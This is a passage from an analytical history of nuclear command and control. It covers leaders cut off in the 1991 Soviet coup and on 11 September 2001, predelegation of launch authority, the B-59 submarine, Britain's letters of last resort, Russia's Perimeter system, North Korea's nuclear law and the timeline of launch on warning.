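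Gorbachev remained the lawful president throughout the coup. Yanaev claimed to be standing in because Gorbachev was ill, but Gorbachev was well and parliament had not approved the change. Under Soviet procedure, as Bruce Blair reconstructed it, the military would have activated a backup Cheget for the vice president if the president had died or been removed. Tsypkin found no evidence that it activated one for Yanaev. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, who supported the coup, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, also had briefcases.

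Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have given a valid order. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space research institute, was teaching in Washington during the coup. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) that the chief of staff could launch missiles by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's, and that the plotters had probably obtained both sets. Boldyrev, however, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. In Tsypkin's similar account, operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining Chegets.

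Stepankov, however, concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was not essential. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that oversaw the defence industry, said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorisation.

Most of these claims are consistent if we distinguish the authority to launch from the physical ability to do so. Boldyrev and Moiseyev were describing the channel through which political leaders authorise a strike, which was closed, while Stepankov and Maslyukov were describing what the military could do without it. On this reading, the plotters could not have sent a valid order through the briefcases, but the General Staff could still have launched. Sagdeyev's claim deserves the least weight because he made it from abroad, before the officers' testimony was public. Moiseyev had a reason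 to present himself as a safeguard. The Los Angeles Times named him as a supporter of the coup, then printed a correction that this had not been established, though Tsypkin still counted him as one in 2004.

A launch would also have needed commanders willing to obey. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who said the three commanders agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the nuclear forces.

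If a warning of attack had arrived on 19 August, Gorbachev could not have received it. The decision would probably have fallen to the General Staff, whose officers would have had to choose between a president they could not reach, a vice president they had not recognised, and their own judgement. On 2 September Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had been sure of his control over the weapons during the coup. According to the Soviet record published by the National Security Archive (2021), Gorbachev answered "Absolutely" and ruled out any loss of central control. The officers' testimony shows that he had no personal control, although the weapons seem to have stayed under central military command. Nunn was not reassured, and went on to co-sponsor the US programme that helped to remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

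Tsypkin thinks the technical safeguards were strong and the weakness was political, because officers who answered only to the president gave way to the KGB out of habit and fear. As far as he could tell, Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin did not change the launch system. But they took the president's bodyguards and telephone lines away from the KGB and its main successor, and by 2004 the guards and lines belonged to a separate protection service that answered only to the president.

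### Washington, 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, US leaders had to decide whether to shoot down hijacked airliners. The order was conventional, but it tested many of the same people and links as a nuclear crisis would: a president away from Washington, a vice president in a shelter, the defense secretary, the Pentagon command centre and NORAD. The official inquiry reconstructed the morning in *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004).

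George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida, and his plane took off at about 9:54 with no fixed destination. He told the commission that for a time he could not reach key officials, including the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and that the line to the White House shelter kept cutting off. Vice President Dick Cheney reached the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. Rumsfeld had gone outside to help the injured after a plane struck the Pentagon, and he did not get to the command centre until shortly before 10:30. Officers there had trouble connecting the civilian aviation agency to their emergency conference. The agency's representative, who had no responsibility for hijackings, did not join until 10:17.

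Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes, and said so again when the aide reported it at 60 miles. The reports were based on the projected path of United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Joshua Bolten, a White House official who was watching, suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order. Cheney's call is logged at 10:18, and at 10:20 Bush told his press secretary that he had authorised a shoot-down.

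Bush and Cheney told the commission that Bush had already approved the idea in an earlier call, just after Cheney entered the room. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of it. The commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records were incomplete. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were taking notes nearby, but neither recorded it. Bolten had not heard any earlier discussion of the subject with the president.

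Cheney was passing on the president's decision if the earlier call took place; otherwise, he ordered the use of force on his own and got approval afterwards. The vice president is not in the military chain of command. Rumsfeld had spoken briefly to Bush after 10:00, but they had not discussed shooting down aircraft. He learned of the order from Cheney at 10:39.

The order also failed to reach the pilots. NORAD's air defence staff in the north-east received it at 10:31 but did not pass it to the fighters over New York and Washington, because the staff were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots had orders only to identify suspicious aircraft. Meanwhile, Cheney told Rumsfeld he understood that the fighters had already shot down a couple of planes. Other fighters took off from Andrews air base at the request of the Secret Service, outside the normal chain of command and with permission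 to fire. Bush and Cheney told the commission that they had not known about these fighters.

Launch authority was never in legal doubt that day, because Bush was conscious and in office. If Cheney had given a nuclear order, the command centre would have asked for the president's authentication code, which his shoot-down order did not require. The same check would have stopped Cheney from relaying a genuine decision by Bush if the president's own line had failed. The dropped calls do not prove that a nuclear order from Bush would have failed, because Air Force One carries equipment for sending one. But if a missile warning had arrived at ten o'clock, Bush would have had to consider it without Rumsfeld and perhaps without Cheney.

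### Instructions to check a president's order, 1974 and 2021

In 1974 and 2021, senior officials worried about how the president might use his authority. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, became alarmed by Richard Nixon's erratic behaviour. According to Knight-Boyle, Schlesinger told military officials that if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch, they should seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Her source is an obituary of Schlesinger published forty years later, so his exact wording is uncertain.

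In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order, according to Knight-Boyle. Milley was especially worried after a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. Milley asked officers only to inform him, while Schlesinger reportedly wanted them to seek approval.

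Both instructions can be defended as prudent. Only people can stop an unwise order, and a reminder to call the secretary of defense or the chairman makes it harder for a president to go around them. The delay would do little harm if the president had started the conversation. Milley could also say that advising was his job, and Schlesinger, as secretary of defense, at least arguably had a place in the military chain of command.

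However, requiring an official's approval for a president's order gives that official a veto that the law does not provide. Kissinger was outside the military chain of command, and Milley was only an adviser. Knight-Boyle notes that officers did not have to follow either man's instruction, and that the two might have been able to do little even after hearing of an order. An officer who held back a lawful order while waiting for approval would have risked severe punishment. Knight-Boyle quotes Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who argued in 2017 that a safeguard based on military disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. A less scrupulous official could use the same method to obstruct a president whose judgement was sound.

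Milley's instruction is easier to defend, as long as it meant only that officers should follow the usual consultation. Schlesinger's, as reported, went further by requiring officers to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out a launch order from the president. Nixon and Trump each kept the legal right to order a launch and the codes to authenticate the order. If a real attack warning had arrived, Milley's instruction would have changed little, because Milley, as chairman, would have been on the call. Schlesinger's could have delayed a response by minutes while officers looked for him or Kissinger, and they would have had to decide for themselves what to do if neither man answered.

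### Failures that recur

The rules for replacing a leader work best when the leader is dead or plainly incapable, and badly when the leader is likely to be back in a few hours. Baker had good political reasons not to transfer power from a president who would wake up that evening, and the Soviet military had good reasons not to recognise Yanaev, so in both cases the right to order a launch stayed with a leader who could not use it.

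Other people then made claims that officers below them could not check. Kirillov had only Varennikov's word that Gorbachev knew the lines were dead. Jones was taking instructions from Weinberger based on an arrangement that some people in the Situation Room wanted to look up. In 2001 the air defence staff received the vice president's order without knowing what the president had said. Officers can use an authentication code to confirm that an order came from the president, but not to determine who should act while the president is silent.

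Communications failed in these crises even though no foreign power had attacked them. The KGB could isolate Gorbachev because it ran his telephones. Vice President George H. W. Bush's plane had no secure voice link in 1981, and President George W. Bush's calls to the White House shelter kept dropping in 2001. A nuclear attack would put much more strain on these links.

When officers were unsure whose order was valid or what it meant, they tended to hold back. The Soviet commanders agreed to block the plotters' orders, and the air defence staff did not pass the shoot-down order to their pilots. This caution did no harm on those days, since there was no nuclear attack to answer and United 93 had already crashed. During a real attack it could prevent retaliation, which is what an enemy would hope to achieve by striking the leaders first.

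## Predelegation and automatic retaliation as answers to decapitation

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders, or cut them off, so that nobody can give a valid order to retaliate. If it worked, the victim's missiles and submarines could survive but never fire. Governments have prepared for this by giving commanders permission in advance, by leaving sealed letters on submarines, and by building a last-resort system that sends launch orders after contact with the capital is lost. All of these let someone launch without hearing from the leader, who may be silent for reasons other than death.

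### How exposed American leaders were

In July 1982 the historical office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a top secret study of "strategic connectivity", its term for the facilities, systems and procedures that link the president and the secretary of defense to the nuclear forces. Burr (2012) published the declassified text in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. The study quotes a 1978 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. According to the board, a president who was in Washington when an attack began could command the forces until the attack killed him or "try to escape and survive, but not both".

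Other studies had found that an attack could come with as little as seven minutes' warning. A president who spent those minutes getting to a helicopter would presumably have had little time left for a briefing and a decision. Nuclear explosions could also have destroyed the helicopter and the airborne command post. Strategic Air Command expected to lose the Pentagon command centre, and could not be sure of sending orders from the aircraft either. An electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that damages electronics, might have disabled the aircraft's equipment.

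Officials had long known about the weakness. In 1960 a Pentagon evaluation group called the command system "fragmented, inelastic, fragile". In 1971 the group found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable it. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan both spent heavily on repairs, and Reagan's 1983 budget included more than $14.7 billion for command and communications. In public he listed this work fourth among his strategic programmes, although he had secretly made it the top priority.

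Burr raises the possibility that the studies exaggerated the danger. Outsiders know little about Soviet targeting plans, and US forces were able to hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Atlantic. The studies also describe what an attack could have done, not how likely a Soviet leader was to order one.

### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

Predelegation was an older and cheaper answer to decapitation. Dwight Eisenhower came to it by thinking about commanders in the field. Knight-Boyle recounts that in February 1956 he asked the National Security Council whether an officer whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. In April Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959, which went to the heads of Strategic Air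 Command, Atlantic Command and European Command, among others.

How much a commander could do alone depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for Lyndon Johnson in 1964, and the National Security Archive later published his summary. A senior commander could act without consulting anyone only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. Eisenhower had considered such an attack "a very much less serious matter" than a strike near civilians.

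In other cases, the commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president or a successor, as far as he could without losing his command. If Soviet forces had attacked the United States and he could reach neither, Strategic Air Command was to strike Soviet territory. If they had attacked only US forces abroad, a commander who could not reach the president, or had no time to, could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against the Soviet homeland.

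The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* records further limits in the orders to Strategic Air Command. The commander had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as he could reach the president. Before retaliating, he needed proof, through procedures approved by the president, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". Censors have removed the procedures, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that proof had to be. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* says that the Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of manned aircraft that he might recall them on the way to their targets. That safeguard became less useful as missiles replaced bombers, because missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

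Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant.

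Even so, the instructions for forces overseas mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet and allied armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, Burr argues, because he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

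John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions. In January 1961 Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of the kind Bundy feared involved Valentin Savitsky, captain of the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel-electric submarines that sailed for Cuba at the start of October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo as well as conventional ones. On 27 October US destroyers found B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the explanation apparently never reached the submarine. The crew had lost touch with Moscow, the batteries were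 almost flat, and men were collapsing from the heat and foul air. Savitsky could not easily tell whether the charges were a signal or an attack.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, recalled decades later that Savitsky thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, helped calm Savitsky. B-59 then surfaced among the American ships.

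Almost every important detail is disputed. Other Soviet submarine veterans have questioned whether Savitsky gave such an order. In his 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger after B-59 surfaced, when US aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns nearby. A captain who took that for an attack might have dived and fired back. Orlov described a consultation, whereas in the popular version three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused. The captains' authority is also unclear. Their formal orders reserved the decision for Moscow, but some remembered an admiral telling them before they left that they could use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull.

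These are the late memories of a few men, and they cannot establish how close Savitsky came to firing. The circumstances are better attested, and they are still troubling. The crew could probably have fired the torpedo without a code from Moscow, so their restraint depended on discipline and judgement. B-59 was out of contact because submarines hide by staying deep and silent, not because anyone had attacked the Soviet leadership. An arrangement that lets a commander act when he cannot reach his leaders has to work for someone in Savitsky's position as well as for the survivor of a real decapitation. Arkhipov was also aboard partly by luck, since he was the brigade's only chief of staff and could have sailed on another submarine.

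### Furtherance and the changes of 1968

McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, turned against predelegation soon after the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive's *FIRST DOCUMENTED EVIDENCE THAT U.S. PRESIDENTS PREDELEGATED NUCLEAR WEAPONS RELEASE AUTHORITY* (1998) suggests that the crisis may have changed his mind, particularly the air force's blunder of test-firing a long-range missile during it. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson renew the predelegation instructions, known as Furtherance, on which the Joint Chiefs had briefed him earlier that month.

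Johnson changed them four years later. On 14 October 1968 his new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, explained to him the orders that would apply if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. Clifford proposed letting commanders strike only one of the two countries and limit their response, since the attack might be an accident. He also proposed that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and that the instructions be split into two documents, the second listing US agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old orders "dangerous". The military chiefs agreed to the changes,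 and Johnson approved them the next day.

China's inclusion in the orders is puzzling, because Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command had allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Burr offers a likely explanation. The first integrated US war plan, drawn up in 1960, called for striking the whole communist bloc at once. A later version let the president spare individual countries, but Furtherance apparently contained no instruction to spare China, and with the president dead, nobody would have been there to give one.

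By 1968 the Soviet Union could also retaliate with enormous force after a full American strike, so the old orders might have turned an accident into the destruction of both countries. But the new orders were harder to carry out, because commanders would have to work out who had attacked and on what scale, with their superiors dead and their communications failing. Two years later, a Pentagon panel doubted that even a president could be sure an attack was under way before someone had confirmed nuclear explosions.

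### Withdrawal and what remains secret

Documents that Burr published show that Johnson revised the Furtherance delegation rather than abolishing it, although Lewis and Tertrais date it from 1957 to 1968. The Pentagon sent the commanders the new instructions in November 1968, with arrangements for passing on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable. Bruce Blair's research indicated that predelegation in some form lasted at least until the late 1980s.

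The last publicly known predelegation was NORAD's, which ended in 1992. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". She adds that better warning and communications made predelegation easier to give up, because they gave a president a better chance of deciding in time.

Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States eliminated predelegation entirely, but the public record does not settle the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that the Clinton White House refused to comment and that unnamed sources said some elements still existed. President Johnson had misled the public about predelegation in 1964, denying that any such authority existed when Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, talked about it. Bundy advised Johnson to put out a statement in case Eisenhower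 accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

### Britain's letters of last resort

During the Cold War, Britain also gave the commander of Royal Air Force Strike Command standing authority to retaliate if a nuclear attack had taken place and neither the prime minister nor any nuclear deputy could be reached. Britain now has nuclear weapons only on submarines, and its last-resort instructions are in a letter.

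Since 1972 each British prime minister has written four letters, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Lewis and Tertrais list the options officials have given past prime ministers: fire, do not fire, make the most reasonable choice, or place the submarine under allied command. A letter that leaves the choice to the commander is predelegation, whereas one that orders the commander to fire or not to fire carries out a decision the prime minister made months or years earlier.

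The public knows that Britain's letters of last resort exist, but their contents are secret, so an enemy cannot count on a letter that forbids retaliation. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless after Britain's destruction can therefore forbid it without weakening deterrence beforehand.

The commander must still judge whether the time has come to open one of the letters. He would have to decide from under the sea whether silence from London meant that the government had been destroyed or that a transmitter had failed. Because Britain's submarine missiles have no coded lock, the crew could launch them even if he judged wrongly.

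### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders also feared decapitation, and in response they developed Perimeter, a backup command system, in the 1980s. Russia has kept it. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish Perimeter from "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that Soviet planners considered in the same decade but never put into service. People often describe Perimeter as if it were that system, able to launch Russia's missiles without human help.

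The Kremlin or the General Staff must first switch on Perimeter. If nuclear explosions are then confirmed on Russian territory and all contact with the political and military leadership has failed, officers on duty can launch rockets that carry radio equipment in place of warheads. While in flight, the rockets transmit the launch order to the surviving forces. The United States had similar rockets until 1991 to send an order when other links had failed.

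Public knowledge of the crew comes mainly from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed him and others. Hoffman described a small crew in a deep, hardened bunker. Outsiders do not know what orders the crew has, or whether its officers may decide against a launch once the conditions are met. Lewis and Tertrais treat Perimeter as the one exception to a strict Soviet practice of not delegating authority. They describe it as closer to predelegation than to automatic retaliation, because the decision passes to officers whom the leaders chose and instructed in advance.

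Perimeter requires confirmed explosions, so a false radar or satellite warning could not trigger it alone. One accidental explosion combined with a communications failure would be harder to tell from a real attack, and the crew would then be the last safeguard. Some writers have since proposed giving the crew's role to an AI system. Perimeter may also reduce the pressure on a leader who fears decapitation. Instead of launching on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive, he can switch the system on and wait.

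### North Korea's law

Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders kept their arrangements secret, but North Korea published its own. On 8 September 2022 it adopted a law under which Kim Jong Un alone decides on nuclear use, unless an attack by hostile forces places his command and control "in danger". In that case, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan "decided in advance", according to the text quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The association sees this as a message to South Korea and the United States, whose forces have practised strikes on the North Korean leadership.

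The condition is much looser than Perimeter's because it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death. A conventional air raid on a command bunker might be enough. The clause does not specify who would judge that the system was in danger, or whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers carrying out standing orders. The reference to an advance plan suggests officers, and there is no public evidence of an automated launch system.

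The 2022 law also created a command organisation to assist Kim, but APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects its role to be nominal. It also warns that the automatic retaliation clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes Kim as balancing his highly personal rule against his wish to get the most deterrence from his arsenal. The clause helps with both, because it lets him threaten retaliation after his death without giving any general independent authority while he is alive.

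North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and put the text online in November. The wording on an automatic strike dates from 2022, although some press reports, such as IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, presented it as a new requirement. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reported that the revised constitution strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) found that it confirmed earlier reports of his greater authority.

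Delegation may be the new element. According to Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, the constitution in effect allows the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim appoints, to decide on retaliation under delegated authority. This is one news outlet's interpretation, but it is compatible with the other reports because Kim would be the source of the delegated power. Babel links the change to two events earlier in 2026: the US seizure of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January, and Israel's killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in February. The timing fits the delegation but not the automatic clause, which is more than three years older than either event.

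### Weighing a mistaken launch against a deterred attack

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that seven commanders hold predelegated authority, about as many as Eisenhower had in mind. In each crisis, every one of them has a 0.1% chance of losing contact with the leadership and launching wrongly. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one commander does so is

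1 − 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.7%.

The risk rises to about 6.8% over ten such crises. Giving each commander a deputy with the same authority and the same chance of error would double the risk in one crisis to about 1.4%.

In practice, the seven commanders' errors might not be independent, because one broken network or false report could affect them all. If they always erred together, the chance of a wrongful launch would be only 0.1%. But a shared failure could also make each commander more likely to err than the example assumes.

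Predelegation's main benefit is deterring a decapitating attack, since retaliating afterward does little for the victims. Let *q* be the chance of such an attack in a crisis without predelegation, and *d* the share of those attacks that predelegation would prevent. If a wrongful launch and a decapitating attack are equally bad, predelegation lowers the total risk only when *q* × *d* is greater than 0.7%.

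| Chance of a decapitating attack per crisis, without predelegation | Share of attacks that predelegation must deter to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than 100%, so it cannot break even |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 14% |

The two disasters need not be equally bad, which helps explain the instructions of the 1950s and 1960s. A mistaken shot at an aircraft over the ocean would do far less harm than a strike on Moscow, so Eisenhower could accept a higher chance of error from his air defence commanders. Under the Furtherance orders before October 1968, one mistake could have meant a full attack on two countries. Clifford's changes reduced the likely harm of an error, though not necessarily the chance of one.

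Nobody can measure *d*, but some things clearly affect it. Predelegation cannot deter an enemy that does not suspect it. Historians did not write publicly about Eisenhower's instructions until the early 1980s, so the instructions could deter Soviet leaders only if those leaders guessed that they existed. A defender of the policy could reply that any careful Soviet planner would have assumed something of the kind. But that planner would already have worried about surviving American submarines and bombers and about a successor who could give them orders, so predelegation deserves credit only for the deterrence it added to those fears.

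A rich state has other ways to make decapitation less tempting. Airborne command posts, dispersed successors and sturdier communications all make an attack less likely to succeed, while leaving the decision with the president. As they improved, the American case for predelegation weakened. North Korea has fewer such options and a system built around one man, so Kim may think a decapitating attack much more likely than an American president would. He made the clause more likely to deter by publishing it, but a frightened officer could easily believe that its condition had been met.

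## Decision time and launch on warning

Perimeter allows a Russian leader to wait out an attack. American planners delegated authority too, but they also tried to make sure a president could decide before the first warhead landed. Launch on warning, which US documents often call "launch under attack", means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and the steps before and after the president's decision take up most of that time.

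### Where the minutes go

Blair, a former missile launch officer in Montana, drew up a timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. A satellite detects the rockets after about one minute. By minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers have until about minute 9 to notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach. A briefing on the threat and the options takes another minute.

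Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so the president may be well into the decision before a second kind of sensor confirms the attack. In Blair's timeline, the president chooses an option by about minute 17.5. The command centre then sends the order, the crews check it, and their missiles leave the silos over five minutes. The last one leaves at about minute 27, when the first Russian warheads could land.

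Estimates of how long the final steps take differ by several minutes, which changes how long the president has to decide. Blair's timeline allows nine and a half minutes from the president's choice to the last launch. Knight-Boyle gives one minute for sending the order and as little as two for the first silo launch, which makes eight with the five-minute firing sequence added. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, had earlier estimated that as many as 400 missiles could be launched less than five minutes after the president's order. Counting back from minute 27, the president would have to choose by minute 17.5, 19 or 22. That leaves between seven and a half and twelve minutes after the briefing, while most experts estimate less than ten.

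The table uses the middle figure of eight minutes. The five minutes for finding a successor is invented, only to show the effect of a delay.

| | Land-based missiles | Land-based missiles, with five minutes spent finding a successor | Submarine missiles aimed at the silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warheads land | Minute 27 | Minute 27 | Minute 15 |
| Briefing ends | Minute 10 | Minute 15 | Minute 10 |
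| Latest decision that lets every silo missile escape | Minute 19 | Minute 19 | Minute 7 |
| Time to decide | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | None |

Missiles from a submarine off the US coast would arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Even with 15 minutes, the president would have to decide three minutes before the normal briefing ended. However, Blair reports that the briefing by the head of Strategic Command may shrink to 30 seconds. A decision by minute 12 might get the first few missiles out of their silos. Cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might give no warning at all.

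An attacker could also combine the two, using submarine missiles against Washington and land-based missiles against the silos. If it launched both at the same moment and destroyed Washington at minute 15, before the president had given an order, the surviving officers would have four minutes to realise that the president was dead, find and contact the successor, brief them and get an answer. A successor who found the war-plan briefing as hard to follow as Richard Schweiker did in 1982 would have to choose in the time left.

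### Why the United States keeps the option

In the 1960s the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental missiles that threatened first the American command system and then the missile silos. US planners responded with a streamlined launch procedure for the president. According to Blair, launch on warning became feasible only in the early 1970s, when new satellites could detect a Soviet launch within a minute. The Soviet Union acquired a similar capability in the early 1980s. Blair and his crewmate practised launching so often that they could fire scores of missiles within a minute or two of receiving an order.

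Missile silos are fixed and their locations are known, so if the president waits, an attack might destroy most of the land-based force. An enemy that expects the missiles to be gone by the time its warheads arrive has much less to gain from attacking them. A quick launch also gets the order out while the president is alive and communications still work. Knight-Boyle traces the present system to the Cold War belief that being ready to launch quickly was the best way to deter a massive surprise attack.

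The armed forces have been the most consistent defenders of launch on warning. Official policy was that the United States could absorb the first wave of an attack and then retaliate, but General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that commanders never accepted this in practice. He said they built a system "to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

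Chambers and colleagues went further in a 2019 report from what Blair calls the Pentagon's in-house think tank. According to Blair, they saw an advantage in the danger that a hurried president might overreact, because Russian leaders could not then be confident of controlling a war they had started. Blair is hostile to the report and may not summarise it fairly, but the reasoning is familiar from other arguments about deterrence.

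### The case for waiting

Blair wanted to abolish launch on warning because he feared that a president would retaliate against a false alarm, particularly in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and are inclined to believe a report of one. William Perry and Tom Collina argue in *The Button*, quoted by Knight-Boyle, that keeping missiles on high alert, with pressure to launch them before an attack destroys them, "could force the president into a dangerous corner".

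A real warning could also lead to a bad decision. Blair describes an exercise in which Jimmy Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would fire the missiles it had held back. The account rests on the memory of one retired general, who told Blair he had stood next to Carter. Carter knew more about nuclear technology than most presidents, so ignorance is unlikely to explain his order.

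Several presidents disliked the procedure. Ronald Reagan wrote of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope" and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time. George W. Bush complained, in cruder words, that he could not get out of the bathroom fast enough to authorise a launch. Barack Obama thought it crazy to make a president decide so quickly on incomplete information.

A defender can answer that launch on warning is optional. The president may wait for radar confirmation or for the first explosion, and a report of a large attack from both satellites and radars is much less likely to be a false alarm than a report from one sensor. But Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that officers can have "very, very high confidence" in a warning, though almost never absolute certainty.

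How much confidence is enough depends on what the president would lose by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is false, *L* the harm done by launching against a country that has not attacked, and *W* the extra harm done by waiting when the attack is real. Once the warning has arrived, launching is the better choice only if

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as waiting through a real attack, the president should launch only when more than about 91% sure that the attack is real. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to about 99%. The calculation leaves out attacks deterred by the threat of a quick launch, and defenders of launch on warning would count that deterrence as the policy's main benefit.

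Supporters and critics mostly disagree about *W*. Blair thought it could be small, because missile submarines at sea can survive an attack and wait months for orders. He estimated in 2018 that the two submarines usually ready to launch in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads. A president who waited would probably lose most of the silos, and many bombers if they were still in peacetime posture, but would keep a force that could devastate any enemy. Blair therefore proposed eliminating the silo-based missiles, which would remove the pressure to use them before they were destroyed.

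The best reply comes from Blair's own description of the command system. Submarines can retaliate only if someone with launch authority survives and can reach them, and he thought the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. A president who waited might then lose the ability to retaliate. Blair accepted the problem and wanted the Pentagon to make sturdier communications its top priority, even at the expense of new weapons. He also thought that if a president chose to wait, someone on the emergency call would almost certainly bring up predelegation.

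His proposal is therefore stronger as a plan for rebuilding the system than as advice to a president who must use the existing one. But launch on warning does not solve the command problem either. It works best against missiles that take half an hour to arrive, because officers then have time to reach the president. There may be no time to use it against submarine-launched missiles aimed at Washington, which pose the greatest danger of decapitation.

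In his 2013 guidance, Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available. Such a compromise might keep much of the deterrent effect, since an enemy could never be sure that the president would wait. But it works only if the officers who brief the president treat waiting as a real choice. According to Blair, people who play the president in exercises still complained, years after the 2013 guidance, that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too soon. Joe Biden issued newer guidance in 2024, but its details are secret.

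Starting the process earlier would give the president more time but less information. During the Cold War, even the most serious false alarms did not reach the president. More recently, officers alerted George W. Bush and Obama several times to launches that might have been threats, partly because some newer missiles can change course in flight and nobody could predict where they would land.

### Options that existed only on paper

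On 26 February 1982, Reagan received his first full briefing on the US nuclear war plan, the SIOP. The outline prepared for the briefing, which the National Security Archive has published, listed three kinds of option for rapid use: very large attacks called Major Attack Options, launch under attack, and "withholds", which would spare chosen countries or cities. According to the archive's commentary, two of the three were not real choices.

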